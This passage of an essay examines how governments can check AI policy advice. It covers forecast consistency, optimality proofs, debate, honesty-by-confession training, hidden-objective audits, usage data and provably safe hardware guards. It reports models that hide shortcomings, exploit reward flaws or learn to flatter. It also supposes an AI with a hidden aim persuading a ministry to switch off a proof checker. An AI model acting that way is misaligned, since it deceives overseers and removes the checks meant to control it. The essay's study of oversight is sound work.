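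Good general forecasters may also be weak on a particular subject. Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September. Repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence of a weakness than a single 5% event, which proves little by itself.

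A program can check forecasts for contradictions before the outcome is known, even if it never will be. Suppose the memo puts the chance of a withdrawal at 30% with sanctions and 20% without them, and a later page puts it at 35% overall. Those figures can't all be right, because the overall chance must lie between the other two. Researchers have found that models with more consistent forecasts also tend to be more accurate, although some kinds of consistency indicate accuracy much better than others. Even perfectly consistent forecasts can be wrong. For example, the memo could give figures of 30%, 20% and 25%, which fit together but could all be far too high.

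### Proving that a plan is the best one allowed

The memo's list of 80 companies comes from a calculation. The ministry has 80 inspectors, one for each sanctioned company, and £100 million a month to compensate its own farmers and traders. Sanctioning a fertiliser company costs the neighbour £3 million a month and requires £2 million in compensation. Sanctioning a shipping company costs the neighbour £2 million a month and requires £1 million in compensation. The memo recommends sanctioning 20 fertiliser companies and 60 shipping companies, which costs the neighbour £180 million a month.

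The AI system may have searched thousands of combinations to find this plan, but an official can check that it is the best one in two lines. If x is the number of fertiliser companies and y the number of shipping companies, then

2x + y ≤ 100 (compensation)

x + y ≤ 80 (inspectors)

Adding the two lines gives 3x + 2y ≤ 180, where 3x + 2y is the neighbour's monthly loss in millions of pounds. So no plan within these limits can cost the neighbour more than £180 million a month, and the memo's plan reaches that figure.

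Mathematicians call a short proof like this a certificate of optimality. In larger problems of the same type, the solver multiplies each limit by a suitable number and adds the results. Finding those numbers may take a lot of computing, but checking them takes only arithmetic. Certificates can become much longer when the plan must use whole numbers, because the solver may have to rule out many cases separately.

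The certificate assumes that the £3 million and £2 million figures are correct. Suppose the fertiliser companies quickly find new buyers, so that sanctioning each one costs the neighbour only £1 million. The certified plan then costs the neighbour £140 million a month, while sanctioning 80 shipping companies and no fertiliser companies would cost it £160 million. The proof is still valid, but it relies on a wrong figure. The certificate also can't show that the largest possible loss will persuade the neighbour to withdraw. A government that expects to lose the money whether or not it withdraws might have no reason to make concessions.

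### Reasoning over written rules

The memo must also comply with sanctions law. An automated reasoning program can test a legal claim once someone has translated the relevant rules into logic. The program takes the rules, the facts of the case and the opposite of the memo's claim, and searches for a situation in which all of them could be true. If none exists, the claim follows from the rules. Otherwise, the program can usually display one, which gives a lawyer a concrete example of how the claim fails.

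US sanctions illustrate how the translation can go wrong. Under Treasury guidance, a company counts as blocked if blocked people or companies together own at least 50% of it. Suppose a blocked businessman owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 50% of a shipping line. The holding company is blocked, so the shipping line is too. A programmer might instead multiply the two shares, get 30% and conclude that the shipping line is free to trade. A checker would accept either conclusion, because each follows from its own version of the rule.

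As with the French benefits rules, lawyers have to read the formal version, preferably while testing it on cases whose answers they already know.

When a law depends on a judgment, such as whether troops at the border are "a serious threat to peace", a program can still prove that the minister has the power to act if the threat is serious. A conditional result like this may be the most useful kind, because the minister can see which finding a person must sign.

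### Putting arguments to the test

The memo's main argument, that sanctions are more promising than mediation, cannot be checked by calculation. One proposal is to have two AI systems debate it, using the method in *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two copies of a model take opposite sides and respond to each other, and a person who knows less than either of them chooses the winner. Training rewards the model for winning. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so telling the truth is the best way to win.

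Debate narrows a large question to a small one. Suppose the first debater argues that sanctions usually work and gives six examples. The second replies that there are fifty comparable cases and sanctions failed in most of them. The first says those failures all involved weaker sanctions. The second names a failure in which the sanctions were at least as strong. The judge could not have studied all fifty cases but can look up that one. Debate could also remedy omissions, because the opponent has a reason to mention whatever the first debater left out, such as mediation.

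Debate between AI models has helped judges in experiments with known answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had models argue about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. The researchers could calculate these percentages only because they knew the answers.

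When two AI models debate sanctions before a judge, the argument may never reach a fact that the judge can look up. It could end in a disagreement over whether the neighbouring country's president fears the army, or over how much food prices matter. The judge then has to decide on some other basis, and may be swayed by a vivid historical comparison. The debate could also leave out an option because both models missed it.

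When a question has no agreed answer, researchers can still measure how often people agree. In TASTE, a test that Anthropic built, AI safety researchers compared pairs of research proposals and judged which was better. At first, their judgments matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the raters discussed their scores and the team kept only the confident ones, agreement rose to 68%. Anthropic estimates it at 77% for the final set of 92 comparisons. The best model tested scored 60%.

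The improvement is encouraging because the matching judgments came from researchers outside the original group, which suggests that discussion brought out reasons other experts would also find convincing. A foreign ministry could have several former diplomats judge AI memos in the same way. But if it can expect at most 77% agreement, a score much higher than that would mean little, and the diplomats could all be wrong about the neighbour.

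For value judgments, officials can instead ask the model to state how it weighed the neighbour's losses against higher food prices, then change the weights and see when the recommendation changes. If it changes only when food prices count for ten times as much, the minister can probably stop worrying about food prices. If a small change is enough, the decision depends on a value judgment that voters never delegated to a model.

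### Twelve papers and five tasks

Very little public research tests AI on this kind of work. Pozniak and Sania searched papers from 2018 to April 2026 on AI, its governance and subjects close to statecraft, and screened 79,954 records, mostly by title and abstract. A search for key terms produced 1,370 leading candidates, which they sorted with help from language models and partly checked by hand. They also examined 500 records that the search would have excluded, and none were relevant.

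Of the 12 papers in the final set, five tested AI on real statecraft, including the simulated wars of Rivera and colleagues and the wargame of Lamparth and colleagues. The other seven used strategy games such as *Diplomacy*. Another 413 papers covered related subjects, such as cyber operations and general negotiation. The count could be too low, because abstracts may not mention relevant tests and governments may have classified evaluations. Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be small for technology that armed forces and foreign ministries already use.

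Pozniak and Sania give five examples of the small tasks they would test separately, leaving people to combine the results:

- For a map of the people and institutions involved, evaluators would look for missing actors, unsupported claims and unmarked uncertainty.
- For a warning about possible escalation, they would measure false alarms, the accuracy of the probabilities and whether deliberate deception fools the system.
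- For a list of policy options, they would ask whether it covers the trade-offs, stays within the law and includes ways to avoid escalation.
- For a review of draft treaty text, they would check the citations and see whether the system noticed ambiguous clauses and new obligations.
- For monitoring an agreement, they would see how the system handles conflicting sources and whether its judgments stay consistent over time.

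Each task would have a card that describes the scenario and what the human does. The card would also list which parts of the result evaluators can score directly, which need expert judgment and which nobody can settle. The evaluators would then compare people working alone, AI working alone and both together. For the sanctions memo, the comparison might show that the AI finds legal problems better than officials do but suggests fewer peaceful options.

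This is the most practical proposal for testing foreign-policy advice, and some of it could start now. Officials could plant three known errors in a draft agreement and count how many the model finds. The difficulty is in recombining the pieces, because the decision depends on how much weight each one receives. A memo could pass every test on the list and still recommend sanctions when mediation would have worked better. Pozniak and Sania leave that step to an accountable official, but there is no test for the official's judgment either.

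### Judgment that can be scored

Judgment is hard to check partly because of the circumstances of the decision. Where people can try things easily and repeatedly, they can measure who has better judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this for AI research by giving models eight open-ended problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. Each model could only decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI system, the same one every time, wrote the code.

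Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The test score of the best result measured how well the choices had worked. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to try the same problems under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model had a multiplier of 2.

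The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. These are good results on a task that people often describe as a matter of taste or experience.

The strongest human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an entirely new component. The test also supplied the problem, so it did not measure whether a model could choose one worth working on.

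A variation on the experiment more closely resembles the minister's position. On four of the problems, the researchers told two models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and took away the practice scores. The models' multipliers fell by roughly half. With only four problems, the drop could be chance, and the human experts never tried the harder version. But we would expect such a drop if part of the models' success came from having a clear score to aim at.

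The minister has less information than those models did. They could still run dozens of experiments, and there was a correct score at the end. The minister can try the sanctions only once, must wait six months, and will have no score that everyone accepts. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that AI systems can exercise judgment, but weak evidence of how well they judge sanctions. It applies better to decisions that a government makes thousands of times, such as when to inspect a ship or how to word a tax reminder.

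### Testing the adviser

When nobody can check an AI's advice, a ministry can still try to find out whether the AI is honest, and developers can to some extent train it to be. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI had a model follow its answer with a report admitting any way it had failed to follow its instructions. The reward for this confession depended only on its honesty and did not affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a fault carried no penalty. When its answer hid a shortcoming, the model often confessed to it, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

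A confession attached to the sanctions memo might reveal that the model never opened two of the reports it cited, which would be useful to know and which an official could verify. Confessions help less with the main recommendation, because someone has to judge during training which confessions are honest, and that is hardest for claims nobody can check. If the model's prediction that sanctions will work is wrong but honestly reported, the confession will not reveal the error.

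Auditors can look for a hidden aim directly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could only ask the model questions, without access to its inner workings or training data. Most ministries that buy advice from an AI company have the same limited access.

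A ministry can still run simpler audits from outside. It can send the same question with a different minister's name, party or stated preference, as AlgorithmWatch did, and see whether the recommendation changes. It can repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model. The test will catch advice that depends on who is asking, but not a model that recommends sanctions too readily to everyone. A clean audit shows only that the auditors found nothing with the questions they asked.

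A ministry's remaining option is to ask several models. Models can share errors, as described earlier, and a ministry does better with a few strong ones than with every one it can buy. In the summer tournament that Wilson analysed, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the team of the ten best.

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading models forecast all 104 matches and place a virtual $100 bet on each. The models chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, so a client who asked all four would usually have heard the same prediction. Their bets still differed a good deal, with returns ranging from a loss of 18% to a gain of 10%. None of the models had a better Brier score than the betting market.

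Two models writing the sanctions memo might likewise both give a 30% chance of withdrawal, while one recommends sanctions and the other advises against them. The minister learns little from the shared forecast but more from the conflicting advice, which probably comes from a difference in how the models weigh food prices, the risk of war or something else that neither memo mentions. Officials can ask each model which it is.

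## Is AI advice growing faster than the output of checkable work?

Officials may need days to test a ten-page memo, and a model can write another in a minute. How serious this is depends partly on how fast AI advice is growing compared with work that a checker can confirm. There are three different quantities to measure, and people often quote a figure for one as if it described another:

- how much people use AI for advice
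- how many artifacts AI produces, such as programs, reports and designs
- how many of those artifacts somebody has actually checked against a stated property.

A company that announces that AI writes most of its code has given a figure for the output of checkable work. The announcement doesn't show how much of that code anyone has proved correct, or how often the company's directors ask a chatbot for advice on strategy.

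### One week, measured four ways

Suppose a ministry's policy staff ask an AI system for advice 400 times in one week, and its programmers give the system 20 coding jobs. Each piece of advice takes 2,000 tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and each coding job takes 500,000. The ministry pays £10 per million tokens, and two of the 400 pieces of advice change a policy.

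| Measure | Advice | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 400 | 20 |
| Tokens | 800,000 | 10 million |
| Supplier's revenue | £8 | £100 |
| Policies changed | 2 | 0 |

Advice makes up 95% of the requests but only 7% of the tokens and revenue, and it accounts for every change in policy. If the programmers obtained a proof for just one of the 20 programs, they produced one checked artifact that week, which none of the four measures shows. If the ministry paid a fixed subscription per person, the bill wouldn't list advice and code separately.

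Real usage is similarly lopsided. In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic compared token use across kinds of work conversation in its chatbot and its office product, Cowork. Conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median, so an app-building conversation used as many tokens as 15 or more explanations.

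Token use tends to rise with the pay of the people who normally do the task, but there are large exceptions. US pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. Asking whether two drugs are safe together takes few words, but the answer can matter a great deal.

### Did users move from asking to doing?

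OpenAI sorts messages to ChatGPT into three types. Asking means seeking information or advice, doing means requesting a piece of work or the completion of a task, and expressing covers the rest. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of a 2025 study of 1.5 million conversations, classed 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. Asking and doing had been about equal in July 2024, but asking had since grown faster.

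The order was different at work, where "doing" came first. *How People Use ChatGPT*, the paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues behind that summary, classed 56% of work messages as "doing". Nearly three-quarters of those asked for some kind of writing.

The title of OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) suggests that the trend towards asking had reversed. The paper's main evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside work. That comparison doesn't show a change over time, and doing was already more common than asking at work in 2025. The ratio could even rise above two while doing became less common, for example if doing stayed at 56% of work messages but fell from 30% to 25% of other messages.

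The newer figures do not show a reversal either, because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, compares asking and doing at work only for September 2026.

Changes in how people use ChatGPT give mixed evidence on whether asking is growing relative to doing. Writing fell from 34% of messages in July 2024 to 21% by autumn 2026, according to OpenAI data reported in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). This suggests a shift towards asking, because writing is the most common form of doing at work. But requests to make or analyse images and other media, most of which are doing, reached 7.8% of messages in the second quarter of 2026.

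Practical advice is now the largest topic on ChatGPT, with 28.1% of messages. Its share was almost the same in 2025, and it became the largest because the share of messages about writing fell. The category also includes tutoring, fitness and beauty tips, so its size is poor evidence of how many people consult ChatGPT about major decisions.

Some of the earlier rise in asking may reflect more personal use. Work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of messages, according to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*. If doing had stayed at 56% of work messages and 30% of the others, this fall alone would have reduced doing from 43% to 38% of all messages.

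### Advice can count as doing

The labels "asking" and "doing" do not match the distinction between advice and checkable work. An AI classifier assigns them using instructions that OpenAI has published. The examples of asking in those instructions include how to choose a health plan, which is a request for advice, and who was president after Lincoln, which is a factual question. The examples of doing include writing code, making an email more formal, and producing a project timeline with milestones and risks.

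A project timeline is both an artifact and advice, because it recommends what to do and when. A foreign minister could receive the same recommendation after typing "Should I impose sanctions?" as after an official types "Write a memo on whether to impose sanctions", but the first message counts as asking and the second as doing.

OpenAI's data on work activities come closer to measuring advice. They use categories from O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in their jobs. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that making decisions and solving problems was the largest category in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, with 21.6% of work requests. Thinking creatively came second with 15.6%. In Germany, the same decision and problem-solving category made up 19.4%.

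Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of American work requests over the year, while "interacting with computers", which covers programming, fell from 11.7% to 6.7%. A natural explanation is that programmers moved to Codex, OpenAI's coding product, which these figures exclude along with company accounts. That move would raise every other category's share even if the number of requests in those categories stayed the same.

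The loss of computer requests explains only a little of the increase in advice's share. Of 100 initial work requests, 11.7 concern computers and 5.5 concern advice. Removing about 5.4 of the computer requests would lower their share to 6.7%, but it would raise advice's share only to 5.8%, well short of 9.0%. To reach 9.0% through removals alone, 39 non-advice requests would have to go. Advice therefore probably grew faster than most other kinds of work request on these accounts.

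This is the best evidence in OpenAI's data that people at work increasingly want advice, but most of that advice probably isn't strategic. O*NET describes ordinary jobs, so choosing which printer to order counts as making a decision. For the same quarter, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists content creation, health-related documentation and information retrieval as the fastest-growing tasks at work.

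### Where the coding went

The products that OpenAI leaves out of these data have grown quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Even if all American work messages to ChatGPT had doubled in a year, the rise in advice's share from 5.5% to 9.0% would mean only about 3.3 times as many requests for advice. Users and requests are different units, but the comparison still counts against the idea that advice is replacing the production of artifacts.

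Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of a small random sample of individual Codex users had delegated at least one task that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Relatively few individuals used Codex, so it looks much less important when measured by users than by tokens.

Use of Anthropic's products split in a similar way. From August 2025 to February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on the Claude website and rose by 14% in traffic from software that connects to Claude directly, according to Anthropic's March report (2026). Coding was moving from the chatbot to automated tools. On the website, management tasks rose from 3% to 5% of use between November and February. Some of these were analytical, such as preparing an investment memo, but others involved answering customers' questions.

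Anthropic's June report covers what people get from their conversations with the chatbot and Cowork. It defines "artifact" broadly enough to include an explanation in a chat window. The most common outputs were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and technical work together made up about a sixth.

More than 80% of the guidance was for personal use. Of the plans and strategies, 44% were for work and 49% were personal. The personal ones were often holiday itineraries and workout schedules, while the work ones were mostly about starting a business or planning online content. The most common output at work was a document or report, at 20% of conversations. Some of these may well contain advice, but we can't tell how many from the count alone.

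Coding products are also becoming a source of advice. Codex can send users a morning brief on their calendar, important emails and anything else it judges to need their attention, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). A brief like that influences which problems a person works on first. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that from August 2025 to early June 2026, the number of individual Codex users who aren't software developers grew 137-fold, and the number in organisations grew 189-fold. Both groups started small, but their growth makes it unsafe to assume that all growth in Codex use is growth in code.

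Output per person has also risen. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Those tokens could be contract drafts or advice on whether to settle a lawsuit.

### Who plans the work?

When people use AI to build things, they still make most of the decisions about what to build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each session and listed the meaningful decisions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

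Claude made the other 30% of the planning decisions. Those decisions are not advice as defined here, because they took effect without a person adopting them. For example, Claude gives advice if it suggests that a benefits program should reject incomplete claims and the programmer agrees, but it makes a small piece of policy if it builds the program that way without asking.

Writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20% of sessions over the period, while fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. So even within a coding tool, a growing share of the work produces results that a checker can't confirm.

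Faster building can also increase the demand for advice. Suppose a manager spends one day planning each project and a team takes nine days to build it, with no overlap, so the manager produces one plan every ten days. If AI cuts the building time to one day, the manager has to produce five plans in ten days and may want help with them.

### How much of the output has anyone checked?

Claude wrote over 90% of the code that Anthropic's staff contributed in September 2026. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Both figures come from a securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). They are strong evidence that the output of checkable work is growing, at least at a company that builds coding models. But they measure the amount of code, not how useful it is.

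Some checking of AI work is routine. The study of Claude Code counted a session as a "verified success" if the user seemed to have achieved their goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as tests that passed, work saved to the project's shared history, or the user saying that the result was right. About 30% of sessions by users in software-related occupations met this standard, compared with about 26% of sessions by users in other occupations.

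The classifier judged that more than 90% of sessions with a reasonably knowledgeable user at least partly succeeded, so the remaining sessions did not all fail. The transcript often contained no firm evidence of success or failure, and somebody may have tested the code later. Even "verified" means much less here than it does for a proof, since a programmer can save faulty code or approve a program after trying it once.

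Formal proof covers far less code. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs first. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this with seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify.

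The project is a large advance for checkable work, though the properties it proves can be narrow. For one library, which supports RISC-V chips, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built with it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't show that those programs produce the right answers.

Nobody can combine 123 libraries and 45 times as much code into a single growth rate. Even with a common unit, proofs could grow quickly while the amount of unproved code also grew. Suppose a company wrote 100 programs in 2024 and proved one correct, then two years later wrote 4,500 and proved 90. Its total output would have grown 45-fold and its proved programs 90-fold, but the number of programs without a proof would have risen from 99 to 4,410.

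### Why checkable work improves and advice spreads

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, has proposed a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training an AI system to solve a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify the result. For example, a developer can have a model attempt a proof 1,000 times and run a checker on every attempt. If three pass, the developer can train the model to produce more like them, and perhaps ten of the next 1,000 will pass.

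Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable for this kind of training. The child benefit payment program meets them fairly well, but advice on sanctions does badly on all of them.

| Condition | Payment program | Advice on sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good answer is | Yes, once the rules are in formal terms | The trade and defence ministries may disagree |
| Checking is fast | Minutes or less | Six months or more |
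| Many answers can go through the check at once | Thousands | One, because the government acts only once |
| The check closely tracks quality | Yes, if the specification is right | Luck and other events also affect the result |
| Answers can be ranked, not just passed or failed | By the number of test cases they handle | By opinion |

The law helps explain why AI has improved so quickly at proofs and programming. It is only a rule of thumb, and it doesn't imply that models will stay bad at everything else. Skills can carry over from checkable tasks to other work, and the results on choosing AI experiments show that a model can exercise judgment when somebody can score the outcome. Developers can also train models on people's opinions of advice. This is quick, but it rewards advice that people like, so it can teach models to flatter.

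The verifier's law is about what models can learn, but adoption depends on other things. Advice is very easy to adopt. Germany's digital minister needs only a chatbot and an hour for five rounds of discussion about his ideas. A payment program, by contrast, has to connect to the ministry's records and bank, pass a security review and work for real claimants.

Busy leaders also have good reason to want AI advice, because asking a system is quicker than finding an official who knows the subject. OpenAI found in 2025 that users gave high ratings to answers when they had asked for information or advice, which helps explain why people come back.

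The two trends have different causes, so both can grow at once. Better training signals can make AI much more capable at checkable work in the same year that many more decision-makers start asking for its advice because it is convenient. Success at checkable work may also increase demand for advice, if a minister who hears that AI has solved a famous problem in mathematics becomes more willing to ask it about sanctions.

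### An argument about who decides

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public over handing decisions to AI. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The article also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

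Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

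Advice on sanctions doesn't fit clearly into either of Amodei's categories. The AI system isn't governing, because the minister decides. But its work also differs from driving, where a passenger can usually tell whether the car has reached the right address. Even if everyone in the dispute agreed that humans must make the final decision, AI's strategic influence could still grow without limit, because advice always leaves that decision to a human.

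The same gap appears in government proposals. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the UK's prime minister, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A minister could arguably provide that oversight just by reading an AI memo and signing it. Independent checks could do more if they include tests of whether the advice changes with the name of the person asking.

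### Too few ministers to count

Usage data for the general public can't show whether strategic advice is growing, because too few people make strategic decisions to affect the totals. If 10,000 ministers, generals and senior officials around the world each sent ChatGPT 20 messages a day about major decisions, they would send 200,000 a day. Users were sending about 2.5 billion a day by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, so this group would account for 0.008% of the total.

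OpenAI classified 100,000 messages a month for its data on 2024 and 2025. About eight of those would come from the 10,000 leaders, or 16 if the leaders doubled their use. The published shares wouldn't show that increase, because OpenAI rounds them to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, or 100 messages, and adds random noise to protect privacy. Leaders who use official accounts don't appear in the data.

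In the survey that accompanied its June report, Anthropic found that 23% of respondents worked in management, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. It interprets this as a sign that managers use Claude mostly for other tasks. Many respondents, especially experienced ones, said AI lacks abilities such as judgment and management. The respondents were not typical of managers in general, but the result suggests that an executive who uses AI every day may not consult it on strategy.

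User counts inside government also don't measure how much AI advice is sought or followed. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil reached 1.7 million users about nine months after launch, but the uses officials describe are mostly paperwork, and a user who asks for advice may not follow it.

The most direct evidence that strategic AI advice is growing is the number of new channels for it. The UAE's cabinet gained 32 AI advisers in 2026, the CIA announced plans for AI to draft its analysts' key judgments, and the Pentagon introduced agents that give commanders options within seconds. None of these existed a few years earlier. Strategic use has therefore almost certainly grown, but these announcements don't show that it is growing faster than checkable work, which has also had an exceptional year.

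A government could collect the missing figures itself. Each year it could count the cabinet papers whose recommendation began as an AI model's suggestion, and the software it runs that comes with a machine-checked proof. Counting the software would be easy, but counting the papers would depend on officials remembering, and admitting, where their ideas came from.

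## How much do uncheckable channels reduce the protection that proofs can give?

A foreign ministry could run only software that has been proved correct and still start a needless war because its minister followed bad advice from an AI. How much this weakens the protection from proofs depends on how much of the harm from AI has to pass through something a checker can block, such as a program, a weapon or a laboratory machine. Nobody has measured that share, but a calculation with invented numbers shows which assumptions matter most.

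Suppose that without proofs, AI would cause 100 units of expected harm (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability). Of these, 40 come through artifacts, such as a faulty program that shuts down a power grid. The other 60 come through advice, such as a memo that leads a minister to start an avoidable war. If checkers demand proofs for the artifacts and this prevents 90% of their harm, total expected harm falls by 36%.

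Some of the harm that proofs prevent may then happen through advice instead. For example, if an AI system with a hidden aim can't get a flawed program past a checker, it might persuade the ministry to switch the checker off. But some advice does harm only if someone then uses a guarded artifact. A terrorist with good advice on making a virus still needs a DNA synthesiser, and a guarded synthesiser can block the request.

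| Assumptions | Fall in total harm |
|---|---|
| Proofs stop 90% of the harm from artifacts | 36% |
| The same, but half of the prevented harm reappears through advice | 18% |
| Half of the harm from advice must also pass through guarded artifacts, and none reappears | 63% |
| Half must pass through guarded artifacts, and half of the prevented harm reappears | 31.5% |

The 63% comes from adding 30 units, half of the harm from advice, to the original 40. The guards then apply to 70 units and stop 90% of them.

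Better proofs would not help much by themselves. If they stopped all the harm from artifacts instead of 90%, total harm would fall by 40% instead of 36%. Growth in the harm from advice matters more. If it doubled to 120 units, proofs would still prevent 36 units, but that would be only 22.5% of the new total.

### Guards on dangerous machines

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want guards almost everywhere that AI could do serious damage. They accept that an AI system's inner workings may stay opaque. A government can still require the system to supply a safety proof with every action it recommends, because checking a proof doesn't require trusting whoever wrote it, and no AI, however intelligent, can prove something false.

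Under this plan, drones, DNA synthesisers, AI chips and other dangerous devices would contain secure hardware that blocks any action until it has confirmed that the action follows a formal rule. Tegmark and Omohundro call this a "provable contract". A "meta-contract" would control changes to the rules, for example by setting a voting procedure. If someone tampered with a device, it would erase its cryptographic keys and stop working.

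Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. The design software would produce only what it could prove safe for humans. Data centres would not run uncertified software, the DNA synthesiser would not make the virus, and the drones would not fly. If an attack has to get past four safeguards and each fails independently one time in ten, all four fail only one time in 10,000. A shared hardware flaw would make that much more likely, but several safeguards are still better than one.

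This is a good argument that much of the harm from advice must pass through guarded artifacts, at least when the advice is about building a weapon. It also explains why supporters of guaranteed safe AI care so much about laboratories and chips. If they can control the few kinds of machine that make viruses, they don't need to control every conversation about viruses.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only way to be certain. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation those axioms allow. So if a safety property has no proof, the axioms allow some situation that violates it, and a powerful AI may find that situation.

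The argument works well for a chip whose circuits are fully known. It is weaker for the outside world. The axioms may allow situations that can't really happen, so a property can hold in practice without having a proof. They may also leave out something that can happen, in which case the property can fail despite a valid proof.

The plan itself also contains an advisory channel, because Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to write the specifications with AI helping to ensure that nothing is missing. If the AI fails to mention a dangerous family of viruses, the synthesiser will perfectly enforce a list that omits it.

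### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics of this approach doubt that proofs could stop close to 90% of the harm that reaches the guards. A proof applies to symbols, and it holds for the world only as far as the model behind it is accurate. Engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. They could show that the program was free of certain faults, but not that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would break on the way down.

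Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which was close to the limit of what anyone could do then. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated. Proving that a new DNA sequence could never hurt anyone would apparently require simulating whole bodies for years, starting from measurements that nobody knows how to take.

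Advice is harder again, because its effect depends on whether the user posts it online, puts it in a speech or ignores it.

Supporters reply that such ambitious proofs are unnecessary. A DNA synthesiser can refuse every sequence that lacks a digital signature from an approved committee of biologists, without predicting what the sequence would do to a human body. Engineers can also design new machines to be easy to verify, which is simpler than analysing existing ones. Proofs about the future don't always require a simulation, either. A physicist doesn't have to follow an ideal spring's movements second by second to prove that it will never gain energy.

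They also point to bridges, which usually stand for many decades when they are built to engineers' rules. A checker could confirm that an AI's design follows the same rules. The critics answer that engineers wrote these rules assuming the designer wants the bridge to stand. A malicious designer could obey every rule and still hide a weakness that the rules don't cover.

The supporters have the better argument about machines with a narrow job. But their solution for the DNA synthesiser moves the difficult judgement to the committee. If the biologists ask an AI system whether a sequence is safe and sign on the basis of its answer, the guard checks only their signature, not the advice that determined what gets made.

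Some advice is simple enough to verify directly. ACAS X is software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues worked out mathematically when some of its instructions are safe, assuming that the aircraft respond as expected. Verification is easier here than for advice to a foreign minister because there are only a few possible instructions, aircraft obey known laws of motion, and everyone agrees that a collision is bad.

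The result of the calculation depends a good deal on the dispute over modelling. If proofs stopped only 30% of the harm that reached the guards, total harm would fall by 12% instead of 36%. At that rate, total harm would fall by only 21% even if half of the harm from advice had to pass through guarded artifacts.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

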